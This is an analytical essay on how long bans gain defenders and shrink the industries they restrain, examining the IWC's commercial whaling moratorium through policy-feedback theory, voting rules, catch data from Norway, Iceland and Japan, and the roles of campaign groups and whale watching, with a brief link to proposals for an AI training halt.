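# How long technology bans create their own defenders and shrink the industries they restrain

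## How a ban changes the politics around it

Commercial whaling has been under a worldwide ban since 1986. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which a group of states founded in 1946 to regulate whaling, voted for the ban in 1982 as a moratorium, meaning a ban declared as temporary or open to review. Forty years after it took effect, no attempt to end it has succeeded. The ban covers only the large whales, and Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, a news-agency report of October 2026, says that Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt commercially. The latest attempt to end the ban came at the IWC's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Tasmania. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda aimed at allowing commercial whaling again was withdrawn on the last day. Changing the moratorium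 requires three-quarters of the votes cast.

The whaling ban was adopted as a temporary measure but still holds after four decades. One possible reason is that the ban itself changed who had a stake in whaling or in its absence. If so, the same process should appear in other long bans. It would also matter for proposals for an AI halt, a binding stop on training AI systems above a stated level of computing power or capability. A halt that gained defenders over time would be hard to undo, whether or not the original reasons for it still held. Without them, it would depend on the political will of its first years.

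### Policy feedback

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the process by which a policy, once adopted, changes the resources and interests that decide its future. The idea's usual slogan, "new policies create a new politics", comes from a 1935 book on the United States tariff by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. Pierson (1993) complained in *When Effect Becomes Cause* that for decades afterwards the field treated policy as the result of political forces and rarely as a cause of them. The article sorted the scattered research into two channels.

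Policies can change politics by changing people's resources and incentives. A policy can create benefits that people then organise to keep. American veterans of the Civil War, for example, built up their lobby after Congress had begun to widen their pensions. A policy can also create an opening for an organiser. The American Association of Retired Persons, which was also a lobby, attracted members by selling them health insurance that filled gaps in public provision. A policy can give a group authority, as when Sweden let trade unions run unemployment funds and more workers joined the unions. Finally, it can lead people to make commitments that are hard to reverse, which Pierson calls lock-in. In the American state pension system each working generation pays for the retired one, so a switch to private saving would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson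 says this is partly why Ronald Reagan could not restructure public pensions, while Margaret Thatcher, whose country had no mature scheme of that kind, could move a good deal of provision into private hands.

The other way a policy changes politics is through information and cues. Pierson draws on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who argued that voters respond to a policy only if they notice an effect (visibility) and can connect it to something a government did (traceability). For example, a manufacturer notices a tariff's effect on his profits, but a shopper who pays more for the same goods seldom thinks of trade policy.

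Nearly all of these examples concern governments handing something out. A ban hands out little and takes a great deal away, so the theory may not fully apply. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, which followed a panel of Americans through their responses to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, assumes that burdens produce feedback just as benefits do. But feedback from burdens can work against the policy. Pierson's example is the wave of American business regulation in the early 1970s. Because the new rules affected many industries at once, executives recognized interests they shared, and they founded or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable to fight for them. A ban could provoke the same response from the industry it restrains. It may differ, though, in its effect on income. A regulated company can pay lobbyists from its continuing earnings, while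 a company forbidden to trade must find the money elsewhere.

Arnold's two conditions also suggest how attention to a ban's losses and gains might shift over time, though this is an extrapolation from his argument, which he did not test on bans. In the first year, the losses are easy to trace because they fall on specific firms and ports. The gains are hard to see because the news doesn't cover whales that nobody killed. Thirty years later, many of the losers are people who would have started companies or worked in the industry without the ban, and they don't know that they lost anything.

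### Why feedback often fails

Pierson warned that his evidence was illustrative and that nobody knew how common the effects were. Two decades later, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) went further in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, arguing that a policy's power to remake politics is "contingent, conditional, and contested". They collected American reforms that failed to take root, for reasons that differ from case to case.

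Some policies did not last because their benefits were spread too thinly for anyone to defend them. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities, but Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible for the same total sum, and the programme was merged into another funding stream a few years later. In other cases, opponents changed what people believed about the policy. Congress passed an extension of Medicare, the public health insurance for the elderly, by a large majority in 1988 and repealed it about a year later, after critics had falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the top premium of $800. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes, but they came back because the reform left in place the rules by which Congress writes tax law.

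The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave work to unemployed young people from 1933, is the failure that most resembles a moratorium. Politicians treated it as temporary and funded it through short-term arrangements. It never became firmly established as an institution, so it had no political base when the Second World War drew young people into the army and the factories. A ban announced as provisional is at the same disadvantage in building a political base.

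Patashnik and Zelizer also describe a successful reform, the 1978 deregulation of the airlines. Congress provided for the abolition of the agency that had shielded the carriers from competition. Airlines that could not survive open competition then merged or failed, which left fewer firms with a reason to want the old system back. The reform lasted even though its benefits were spread over millions of passengers who were barely organised.

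### Concentrated and diffuse interests

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the passengers had no organisation. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year a ban costs ten firms $10 million each and gives 100 million people a benefit that each values at $2. The public gains $200 million and the firms lose $100 million, so the ban is a net benefit. Yet getting rid of it would be worth $10 million a year to each firm, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $2. Members of the public can also hope that others will do the work, since everyone enjoys the result whether or not they helped, which is known as the free-rider problem. Olson's argument implies that a group with a concentrated interest, like the firms, will usually be better organised than one with a diffuse interest, like the public, even when the diffuse group has more at stake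 in total.

When a ban begins, the restrained industry (the firms, workers and suppliers whose activity the ban stops or limits) is normally the concentrated side. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that when a reform takes profits from a well-organised group to benefit the general public, the public tends to lose interest while the losers gather resources to fight the reform again. They allow that some policies with diffuse benefits last, usually because they change institutions or send substantial resources to the organisations that deliver them, which then have their own interests to protect. Even in these cases, the public itself rarely organises.

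A constituency here means a group with a material, professional or moral stake in keeping or ending a policy and some means to act on it. The general public seldom qualifies. A ban's defenders are more likely to be campaign groups with salaries to pay, a competing industry that earns more while the ban holds, and the permanent staff who serve a treaty's member states between meetings.

This section examines the claim that a long ban reverses the original imbalance, so that its defenders become the concentrated side. The claim rests on two causal chains. In the first, the ban creates work for people who monitor it, campaign for it or sell a substitute for the banned product. Their organisations gain staff, members and income that depend on the ban, and use them to press governments to keep it. In the second, the ban cuts off the industry's revenue, so owners scrap ships or plant, skilled people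 leave and suppliers find other customers. Restarting then becomes more expensive, fewer people stand to regain a livelihood, and the pressure to lift the ban weakens. Either chain can operate without the other. An industry may shrink without any particular group gaining, in which case the ban survives because nobody objects to it. That is a weaker result than a reversal and probably a more fragile one.

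### Why the voting rule matters

How many defenders a ban must gain, or how far the industry it restrains must shrink, to keep the ban in place depends on the voting rule for changing it. Under a three-quarters rule, a proposal passes only if the yes votes are at least three times the no votes. If 60 states vote, 45 must vote yes, so 16 opponents can block the change. Those 16 are a blocking minority, meaning enough votes to stop a change under a supermajority rule. Under a simple majority rule, the ban's defenders would need 30 votes.

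| States voting | Yes votes needed, simple majority | No votes that block | Yes votes needed, three-quarters | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21 | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| 60 | 31 | 30 | 45 | 16 |
| 89 (all IWC members) | 45 | 45 | 67 | 23 |

The moratorium needed a three-quarters majority to pass in 1982, and removing it requires the same majority. This rule favours whatever is already in place, which has also worked against conservationists. At Hobart, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, first introduced by Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay in the late 1990s, fell four votes short of three-quarters, Rhein-Zeitung reported. More than 60 of the 89 member states attended. If exactly 60 voted, 41 were in favour, and governments that want a new sanctuary presumably also want to keep the moratorium. Its defenders would then have more than twice the votes they need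 to block its removal.

### Three tests

Arithmetic like this makes it easy to believe, for the wrong reasons, that long bans create their own defenders. A ban may last because it gained defenders over time, or because it had sixteen reliable supporters from the start. Telling these apart requires checking, in each case, whether the ban created its support, whether that support lasted, and whether it affected decisions.

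Causation is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Bans that have lasted for decades are the ones that survived, and Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist Andrea Campbell's complaint that research on feedback has tended to pick cases in which feedback appeared. The defenders may also have existed before the ban and brought it about, and the industry may already have been failing, which would explain why governments dared to ban it. Pierson advised following tangible resources, since money and formal access can be traced from the policy to the group, and finding a comparable case without the supposed effect. If an industry shrank just as fast in a country with no ban, that is strong evidence against the claim that the ban shrank it.

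Measuring a ban's effects in a single year can mislead in either direction about whether they will last. The American state pension is now about as secure as any programme in the country, but in the 1940s it looked weak enough for its own advocates to worry about its survival. Congress had already brought the first payments forward from 1942 to 1940, and it strengthened the system again in 1950. A ban's effects last if campaign groups keep their members and income after the publicity has passed, and if the industry stays small when prices rise or the rules loosen.

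Finally, the change has to affect decisions. Pierson describes a study of five American states in which expert support for unemployment insurance achieved little without strong backers in the legislature. Something similar may be true of public opinion on whaling. OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a campaign group's July 2026 press release, cites a poll in which 64 per cent of people in Antigua and Barbuda opposed commercial whaling and 68 per cent did not know that their government supported it at the IWC. A conservation trust paid for the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but Arnold's conditions would predict this pattern, since people do not punish anyone for a policy they don't know about. The government had its own reasons for its position. Asked in 2024 about a possible bargain with Japan, its IWC commissioner pointed to more than $200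 million of Japanese support over two decades and asked whether that was wrong.

The blocking minority complicates this last test. If 60 states vote and 41 already back the moratorium, winning over one more does not affect whether it survives, but it would be decisive if support had fallen to 15. Growth in the number of defenders is therefore weak evidence of influence unless we know how close the vote would have been without them.

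## What the whaling moratorium left of the whaling industry

Most of the whaling industry disappeared before the moratorium. Around 1960, about twenty Japanese, Norwegian, Soviet, British and Dutch factory ships, which haul whales aboard and process them at sea, worked in the Antarctic each southern summer. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by five campaign groups, puts the world catch of the 1960s at more than 700,000 whales, or about 70,000 a year. By the early 1980s only Japan and the Soviet Union still sent factory ships south, and the IWC's catch limits allowed roughly 10,000 to 15,000 whales a year. In 2025 the three countries that still hunt commercially killed about 750 whales.

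| Period | Ships | Companies | Whales killed per year | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | About 20 factory ships in the Antarctic, with their catcher boats | Private firms in four countries and a Soviet state fleet | About 70,000 | Oil for margarine and soap; over 200,000 tonnes of meat a year in Japan |
| Early 1980s | Japanese and Soviet factory ships; coastal boats elsewhere | One factory-ship company in Japan; boat owners in Norway | 10,000 to 15,000 permitted | Mostly meat, with Japan the largest buyer |
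| 1990s | One Japanese factory ship; Norwegian fishing boats | One factory-ship company in Japan; boat owners in Norway; none active in Iceland | About 300, rising to about 1,100 | Meat, in Japan and Norway |
| 2024 to 2026 | One factory ship and five small coastal boats in Japan; about ten boats in Norway; two in Iceland | One factory-ship company in Japan; two dominant firms in Norway; one fin whale company in Iceland | About 750 in 2025 | Meat, with large unsold stocks in Japan |

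These figures include whales killed under research permits but not the subsistence hunts of indigenous peoples, which the IWC allows.

The law, the capacity of the ships and demand from buyers each limit a season's catch. The lowest limit determines the catch, so a ban reduces it only where ships could take more whales and buyers would pay for them. Norway is the best place to check this because its government has allowed commercial whaling since 1993 despite the moratorium.

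### Norway: a quota that whalers don't use

In the decade before the 1982 vote, Norwegians killed about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. The minke is one of the smaller species the moratorium covers. Norway lodged a formal objection, which exempts a government from a decision under the IWC's founding convention, but it still stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season. The campaign groups attribute this to the threat of American sanctions on Norwegian seafood. *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026* (Biuw and Øien, 2026), the yearly advice of Norway's Institute of Marine Research, describes a temporary halt during which the government set up a research programme on the stock, and this is compatible with the campaign groups' account.

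For about a decade after the hunt resumed, the quota limited the catch. Whalers took 218 of the 232 permitted animals in 1995 and 625 of 671 in 1998. In 2006 the government raised the quota from 796 to 1,052, but the catch fell from 639 to 544. Since then whalers have never used much more than two-thirds of the quota.

| Year | Quota | Catch | Share used | Boats that took whales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
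| 2003 | 711 | 647 | 91% | 34 |
| 2005 | 796 | 639 | 80% | 31 |
| 2010 | 1,286 | 468 | 36% | 18 |
| 2014 | 1,286 | 736 | 57% | 21 |
| 2018 | 1,278 | 454 | 36% | 11 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 507 | 51% | 9 |
| 2025 | 1,406 | 429 | 31% | 10 |

Between 2003 and 2025 the fleet shrank by 71 per cent while the catch fell by 34 per cent, so the average boat now takes more than twice as many whales. The catch has also become concentrated in a few boats. In 2023 one boat took 220 whales, 43 per cent of the total. In 2025 three boats took 65 per cent, according to *Sjøpattedyrutvalget 2025* (Moan, Biuw and colleagues, 2025). The boat numbers from 2005 to 2023 come from *Høring* (2024), a consultation paper by Norway's fisheries directorate, Fiskeridirektoratet. The 2003 figure is a Norwegian newspaper's count, relayed by the Irish whale charity IWDG.

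Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026) gives the catch for 2026 as 418 minke whales, against a quota of 1,641. Much of the gap comes from the way Norway calculates the quota rather than from a collapse in whaling. Biuw and Øien explain that the base quota for each year from 2022 to 2027 is 917 animals, with 664 in the north-east Atlantic and 253 around Jan Mayen, a remote island where Norwegians have not hunted since 2010. The quota keeps growing because the government adds the animals that whalers left uncaught in the north-east Atlantic earlier in the same period: 83 in 2022, 157 in 2023, 249 in 2024 and 235 in 2025. These 724 animals bring the total to 1,641. Norway's Marine Mammal Advisory Board, a panel of scientists, preferred to carry over only the 2025 shortfall, which would have given a quota of 1,152.

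Still, the 418 whales caught were only 63 per cent of the north-eastern base quota of 664, and the main reason seems to be a lack of buyers. In 2023 the fishermen's sales organisation, Norges Råfisklag, required whalers to make all sales under delivery contracts agreed with buyers before the hunt began. Under such a rule, orders limit the catch well before the quota does. The directorate told the German news agency dpa that the 2026 hunt closed after the whalers had finished their work, Rhein-Zeitung reported. Polls cited by the Environmental Investigation Agency found that the share of Norwegians who often eat whale fell from 4 per cent in 2019 to 2 per cent in 2022. Eurofish Magazine's *Whales face various environmental pressures* (2026) also links the low catches to demand and the fleet's economics, and notes that surplus meat can end up in pet food.

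The whales' movements explain a smaller part of the gap between catch and quota. Moan and colleagues suggest that the 2025 catch was below the long-run average of 498 because minke whales have shifted east into Russian waters, where Norwegians cannot hunt. That shift could account for about 70 of the nearly 1,000 whales by which the catch fell short of the quota.

State support has not reversed the trend. The Environmental Investigation Agency says this support has included fuel tax exemptions, freezers and advertising campaigns, and in some years equaled at least half the value of the whale meat landed. The owners may also be getting old. When the fisheries directorate proposed replacing yearly whaling permits with open-ended ones, the whalers' association, Kvallaget, objected that the change would in effect shut out boat owners over 75. It also mentioned that the industry has difficulty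 making a profit.

### Iceland: one company with one main customer

Iceland did not object to the moratorium in 1982, so the ban applied to it. From 1986 to 1989, Iceland killed about 90 whales a year under research permits and exported most of the meat to Japan. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation declaring that it did not accept the moratorium. Many other members consider the reservation invalid. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

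Since then one company, Hvalur, has done all the fin whale hunting. The Environmental Investigation Agency's catch table and later news reports show fin whale catches in only 10 of the 21 seasons from 2006 to 2026. Press agencies disagree on how many whaling companies remain. The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Hvalur as the only one, while The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026), an AFP report, counts two. The second is presumably a firm licensed to hunt minke whales. This makes little practical difference, since Icelanders killed only one minke whale between 2021 and 2023.

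Hvalur hunted no whales in 2024 or 2025, for partly different reasons. In 2024 the fisheries minister did not issue a permit until June, and then only for that year, after inspectors had documented slow and painful deaths in earlier hunts. In 2025 Hvalur held a licence but blamed the Japanese market. The Animal Welfare Institute's *Will Japanese Protectionism Sink Icelandic Whaling?* reports that almost all of Hvalur's catch went to one buyer, the Japanese whaling company Kyodo Senpaku. Kyodo Senpaku imported about 2,500 tonnes of Icelandic meat in 2023 for more than $20 million, and most of it was still in cold storage two years later. In October 2024 the company announced that it would import nothing from Iceland in 2025.

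Hvalur's two ships went out again in June 2026. Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026) reports that the season lasted 94 days and that bad weather kept the ships in harbour for about 25 of them. The quota was nominally 150 whales, but the licence reserved 34 of these for waters east of Iceland. According to *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026), in the local newspaper Skessuhorn, this was too far away to tow the carcasses back to the whaling station in the west. The usable quota was therefore 116, and Hvalur took 80 per cent of it. Weather and ships explain the shortfall better than a lack of orders does, but it is unclear who will buy the meat. The charity Marine Connection's *Commercial Whaling* reports that Hvalur announced in 2026 that it would stop selling fin whale meat to Japan, and that fewer than 2 per cent of Icelanders eat whale.

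The government plans to submit a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027, and it has a majority in parliament. In June it was still promising the bill for the autumn, so the date may slip again. Hvalur also holds a five-year licence that an interim government issued in 2024. But the ban would close only one company, which has not hunted in about half of its seasons, so it threatens far fewer livelihoods than a ban on a whole fleet would. If the bill passes, domestic politics will have ended Icelandic whaling, which the moratorium only interrupted in four decades.

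### Japan: research whaling and the factory ship

Japan also objected to the moratorium and killed 5,519 whales under that objection. It withdrew the objection after the United States threatened to end Japanese fishing in American waters. From 1987 it hunted under a clause in the IWC's founding convention that lets a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Kyodo Senpaku, a new company formed from the assets of Japan's largest whaling companies, ran the hunt and sold the meat.

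The Environmental Investigation Agency counts 17,637 whales killed under Japanese research permits by 2019, slightly more than the 17,337 Norway has killed in all its whaling since the moratorium. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme at the time was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan stopped it and started a redesigned one the next year. Whatever their scientific value, the permits preserved an industry. For three decades they kept a factory ship, up to four catcher boats and their crews in work, and they kept a modest supply of whale meat on the market.

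Japan tried again to have the moratorium lifted in 2018, failed, and left the IWC on 30 June 2019. Its withdrawal ended its distant-water whaling, which had continued through 33 years of the moratorium, because Japan confined its commercial hunt to its territorial waters and exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a state controls fishing. Its catch fell as a result. The research fleet had killed 1,337 minke whales in the Antarctic between 2015 and 2019, in addition to its catches in the North Pacific. From 2020 to 2023, Japan's entire commercial catch was about 300 whales a year.

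The government has since paid to keep the smaller industry going. The Animal Welfare Institute puts state support in 2022 at more than $50 million in subsidies, grants and interest-free loans. Japanese whalers killed 270 whales that year, so the support came to about $185,000 per whale, although the true subsidy is lower because Kyodo Senpaku must repay the loans. In 2024 the company launched a 7.5 billion yen (about $47 million) factory ship, the Kangei Maru, to replace the Nisshin Maru, which had served for more than thirty years. In *世界唯一の捕鯨母船「関鯨丸」博多港初入港* (2026), the Japanese broadcaster KBC calls the Kangei Maru the only whaling factory ship in the world.

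Sales have not kept up with this investment. Before the 2024 season, Japan had more than 4,300 tonnes of unsold whale meat in freezers, nearly half of it Icelandic. Kyodo Senpaku then faced a revenue drop of up to 20 per cent, and the Animal Welfare Institute estimates that the number of restaurants serving whale has halved since 2021. The stock figures and the restaurant count come from campaigners, but the company's actions suggest that it also sees a shortage of customers. When the Kangei Maru visited the port of Hakata in August 2026, visitors could get free whale croquettes and rice bowls. Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to encourage more people in the city to eat whale.

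Japan's catch also falls short of its quota, though by less than Norway's. In 2025 the factory fleet took all 60 of its fin whales, 143 of 153 Bryde's whales and 35 of 56 sei whales. Coastal boats took 88 of 144 minke whales, according to a Kyodo News report in Japan Today, though Marine Connection puts the minke catch at 55. On Kyodo's count the total was 326 of 413, or 79 per cent. Weak demand does not necessarily explain the whole gap, since small boats off Hokkaido can also miss a quota because of weather or because the whales are elsewhere.

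### How much of the decline the moratorium caused

Britain last sent a fleet to the Antarctic in the 1962–63 season and the Netherlands in 1963–64, and Norway gave up Antarctic factory whaling a few years later. Shrinking catches and competition from cheaper vegetable oils forced them out, rather than a ban. Their fleets had killed so many of the large whales that each voyage brought back less. Eurofish Magazine describes how the industry moved from one species to the next as each became scarce.

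By a rough calculation, the moratorium can account for at most about a fifth of the fall in world whale catches. Catches fell from about 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s to about 750 in 2025, a drop of some 69,000. If whalers were taking 10,000 to 15,000 a year when the IWC voted in 1982, between 79 and 87 per cent of that drop had already happened. Earlier IWC rules explain some of the earlier decline, including a 1979 ban on factory ships except for hunting minke whales. But the IWC had mostly protected species only after fleets had depleted them.

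The moratorium's clearest effect was on countries that stopped commercial whaling and never returned. Brazil, Peru, Spain, South Korea and the Soviet Union all stopped between 1985 and 1987, and the timing is hard to explain by market forces alone. Pressure from the United States also helped. Any member could opt out of the moratorium by objecting, but Norway and Japan stopped or changed their hunts when the United States threatened their seafood exports or fishing rights. In 1985 the International Whaling Commission also classified the minke stock hunted by Norway as protected, because its scientists found the catch data worrying. That classification would have called for a halt even without the moratorium.

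Norway's later history suggests that much of the shrinkage would have happened anyway. Between 2003 and 2025, seven in ten boats left the hunt even though Norwegian whalers were legally allowed to hunt and their quota almost doubled, so the moratorium can't have driven them out by forbidding them to hunt.

The moratorium could have caused some of the industry's decline indirectly. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) bans commercial trade in the species that the International Whaling Commission protects. Norway, Iceland and Japan opted out and can legally trade only with one another, so Norwegian whalers have very few foreign customers. Norway's halt to commercial whaling after 1987 may also have broken the habit of eating whale meat. For five years, shops had only the meat from small research hunts, and people who did not grow up with whale meat may never have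 started buying it.

Kyodo Senpaku acted on a version of this idea. It believed that consumers had drifted away because too little whale meat was on sale, and that selling more would bring them back. The 2023 import from Iceland in effect tested this theory, and the unsold stock is evidence against it. The result might have been different in 1990, when more Japanese adults had eaten whale as children, although demand had already been falling for a generation by then. Japanese food statistics record more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s, and most of the fall from that level came before 1986, as catches shrank and chicken and pork became cheap.

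The moratorium most likely ended a fifth or less of the peak industry, and did so sooner than falling demand would have. It probably prevents much less whaling today. Norway and Japan leave hundreds of permitted whales uncaught every year, so lifting the ban would add little to the catch unless export markets also opened or governments paid for a larger hunt.

In the second causal chain, a ban cuts off an industry's revenue and the industry then shrinks. Whaling did shrink, but it was already in steep decline, and it kept shrinking even in the one country where whalers caught less than the law allowed. An industry with growing sales would be a much harder test of this causal chain.

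### What money could rebuild

Whalers have resumed hunting more easily than one would expect in an industry shrunk by a ban. Norway's commercial catch rose from 226 whales in 1993, the first year after the halt, to 625 five years later. The boats belonged to fishermen who could earn a living from other catches during the halt. The Icelandic company Hvalur caught 93 fin whales after two idle seasons. Before Japan's 2024 hunt, campaign groups warned that its harpooners might have no experience with fin whales, which the country had not hunted since 2011. A year later, the harpooners filled their fin whale quota.

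The Kangei Maru, which replaced the Nisshin Maru, is the most expensive evidence that a state can replace lost whaling equipment. It is weaker evidence that an industry can come back from nothing, because Japan never stopped whaling. The Nisshin Maru sailed under research permits through most of the moratorium, so Japan still had crews to transfer and a company to order the new ship. Britain and the Netherlands, which lost their fleets in the 1960s, would have to start without whaling crews or a whaling company, and neither country has tried.

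The industry has found it harder to replace its customers than its ships. Public money covered much of the cost of catching whales, and cheap loans helped build a vessel to process them, but few people buy the meat. Kyodo Senpaku must still repay at least 375 million yen (about $2.4 million) a year for twenty years. That is roughly $10,000 for each of the 238 whales the factory fleet killed in 2025, before fuel and wages. The debt gives the company a reason to keep hunting into the 2040s, and it gives the government that lent the money a reason to let it. Pierson calls this kind of commitment lock-in, and here it helps the industry that the moratorium was meant to stop.

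## Campaign groups and whale-watching firms as defenders of the whaling moratorium

Most of the best-known groups that defend the moratorium were founded before the 1982 vote that adopted it, so the ban can't have created the movement that won it. The International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) dates from 1969. Greenpeace first confronted Soviet whalers at sea in 1975, and two years later one of its former activists founded Sea Shepherd, which sends ships to obstruct hunts. The exception is the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which began in 1984.

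Many governments also sided with the campaigners early on. *Putting a Price on Whales To Save Them* (Babcock, 2013) recounts that a United Nations conference recommended a ten-year moratorium in 1972 and that environmental groups began attending IWC meetings as unofficial observers. Between 1979 and 1983 the IWC grew to 41 members, many of them openly opposed to commercial whaling or doubtful about it. In 1982, 25 states voted for the moratorium, seven voted against it and five abstained. The 25 votes in favor were almost three times the nine needed to block a repeal at that turnout.

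### How a ban keeps a campaign going

Before 1982, campaigners who wanted fewer whales killed had to argue about catch limits for one species and one ocean at a time. The moratorium replaced these arguments with a single rule. A group can now tell its supporters that commercial whaling defies a worldwide ban. Supporters can understand this message without knowing how many minke whales live off Norway, and it works even though Norway's objection legally exempts the country from the ban.

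The ban also leaves campaigners with only a few countries to blame. In February 2026, 12 groups, including EIA, IFAW and the Animal Welfare Institute, launched a joint petition against commercial whaling. EIA's announcement, *Conservation organisations unite to seek the end of all commercial whaling*, names Iceland, Japan and Norway and reports that more than 45,000 whales have been killed with their governments' approval since 1986. Campaigners against plastic in the sea have far more companies and countries to blame, which makes it harder to direct anger at any of them.

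The IWC has met every second year since 2012, which gives the groups a date to campaign towards. The coalition launched its petition on World Whale Day in the ban's anniversary year, seven months before the meeting in Hobart. That September, the whale charity ORCA published a post for its readers, *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026), that presented the meeting as a pivotal moment. After the previous meeting, in Lima in 2024, OceanCare's press release *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* (Presseportal, 2024) celebrated the defeat of an attack by Japan's allies.

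Meetings of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) probably help campaign groups raise money, because petitions collect the addresses of people the groups can later ask for donations. It is unclear how much the meetings help, but the groups' accounts should show whether donations rise in the years when the IWC meets and fall in between.

Finally, campaign groups can take part in IWC meetings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), from a service that covers environmental negotiations, says that in 2016 the IWC first let the groups speak during its meetings and attend some sessions held between meetings. At the Lima meeting, Chile's Cetacean Conservation Center, a member of the later petition coalition, spoke in the debate on the scientists' work. Australia's delegation included two campaigners, one from the Australian Marine Conservation Society (AMCS)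 and one from Humane Society International. The Animal Welfare Institute helped pay for the Bulletin's coverage of the meeting, though the writers alone were responsible for the content.

The IWC does not give every campaign group access. At its Lima meeting, it refused observer status to a Sea Shepherd organisation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Sea Shepherd had built its reputation on confrontations at sea, but its best-known opponent, Japan's whaling fleet, left the Antarctic in 2019.

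Most of the groups could survive without campaigning on whaling. EIA also investigates illegal logging, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and the trade in elephants, pangolins and tigers. In a quiet year, a group with several campaigns can pay for its whaling work out of general income, while a whaling company without customers can't fund its lobbying that way. But such a group also has less to lose if the ban ends, and a return of large-scale whaling might even bring in more donations than the ban does.

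### What whaling earns and what campaigners spend

In a 2012 *Nature* article, *A market approach to saving the whales*, Christopher Costello, Leah Gerber and Steven Gaines estimated that whaling earned about $31 million a year in profit and that campaign groups spent about $25 million a year opposing it. They proposed that the IWC give its members tradable quotas. Campaigners could then pay whalers for quotas and leave them unused.

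The profit estimate seems to rest on a value per whale. Onofri and Nunes (2015), in *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*, quote the article's figures as about $13,000 for a minke whale and $85,000 for a fin whale. Gerber, in *Buying Whales to Save Them*, later put the yearly catch at roughly 1,000 whales under research permits and 590 in commercial hunts. If all 1,590 were minke whales, the profit would be about $21 million. For the profit to reach $31 million, about 140 of them would have to be fin whales, which is close to the number of fin whales Iceland caught in 2010.

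In *Save the Whales . . . Going Once*, Cook put whalers' profit at $31 million "if not less". This probably overstates what they earned, because Japan caught most of the research whales and its hunt depended on public money. Catches have also fallen since. In 2025 whalers killed about 750 whales, 60 of them fin whales, which at the same values gives a profit of about $14 million.

The spending estimate is based on the expenditures of Greenpeace USA, Greenpeace International, Sea Shepherd, WWF International and WWF UK. It leaves out IFAW, EIA and the Animal Welfare Institute, which is one reason to think it is too low. But most of these organisations also campaign on other subjects, so the total depends on how much of their spending counts as opposition to whaling. Because the estimate combines five budgets, it does not show how much any one group relies on whales for its income.

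Even if both totals are right, they do not show that the two sides were evenly matched. The groups spent their $25 million on campaigning, while whalers would have spent only part of their profit on lobbying. But whalers have governments to argue for them. The Japanese support that Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner cited comes to about $10 million a year for one small country. Japan may have had other reasons for giving it, but the sum is large compared with the budget of any whaling campaign.

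In *Will a catch share for whales improve social welfare?*, Smith, Asche and colleagues responded to a longer version of the proposal, which Gerber, Costello and Gaines (2014) published as *Conservation markets for wildlife management with case studies from whaling*. They objected to using donations to measure what the public would pay to protect whales, but did not recalculate either total. Donations understate what the public would pay because of the free-rider problem, so even a large sum raised by campaigners might be a small fraction of that amount. They cite an estimate that American households would pay around $10 billion a year to protect another marine mammal, the Steller sea lion.

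They also expected legal quotas to change the politics of whaling. A lawful trade could bring whale meat to new buyers, and campaigners would then have to outbid those buyers. Quotas with a cash value would also attract new claimants. Membership of the Atlantic tuna commission stayed between 10 and 20 from 1970 to 1995, but reached 48 by 2010 after the commission introduced national quotas. Under the moratorium, campaigners do not have to pay for each whale that stays alive, so they have a material stake in the ban regardless of its effect on their donations.

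A market in whaling permits could be expensive for campaigners. ASU's *Market-based approach to whaling* (2017) describes a later study by Gerber and others that modelled such a market in Norway. In 2025, Norwegian whalers left 977 of 1,406 permitted whales uncaught. If each permitted whale had come with a tradable permit, campaigners could have bought 977 permits without reducing the catch.

In *The price of whales*, Cherfas reports that Greenpeace called the quota idea "abhorrent" and asks what would happen to campaigners' income if the whales were saved. It is reasonable to suspect a financial motive, but Greenpeace's reaction doesn't confirm one. ASU News' *Can we save whales by putting a price on their heads?* attributes the opposition instead to a concern that quotas would make commercial whaling look legitimate. A group could hold that view even if it cost money. Smith and colleagues,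 who did not base their case on the immorality of killing whales, also thought the scheme could leave whales worse off.

### Whale watching

Whale watching earns far more than whaling. Cisneros-Montemayor and colleagues (2010), in *The global potential for whale watching*, put its value at about $2.1 billion a year. Onofri and Nunes trace the same figure to a 2009 survey by O'Connor and colleagues, which IFAW commissioned. Babcock quotes an older pair of estimates that allow a fairer comparison because both measure revenue, with more than $1 billion for whale watching and about $50 million for whaling.

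These sums overstate the industry's stake in the moratorium. Cisneros-Montemayor and colleagues count trips to watch any marine mammal, from a boat or from the shore, so their total includes animals that the ban does not cover. Many operators also work far from any hunt. A firm in California would lose almost nothing if Norway killed another hundred minke whales, so it has little reason to pay for lobbying at the IWC. The industry as a whole gains a great deal from living whales, but each firm's gain from the ban is small and uncertain, which makes this a diffuse interest in Olson's terms.

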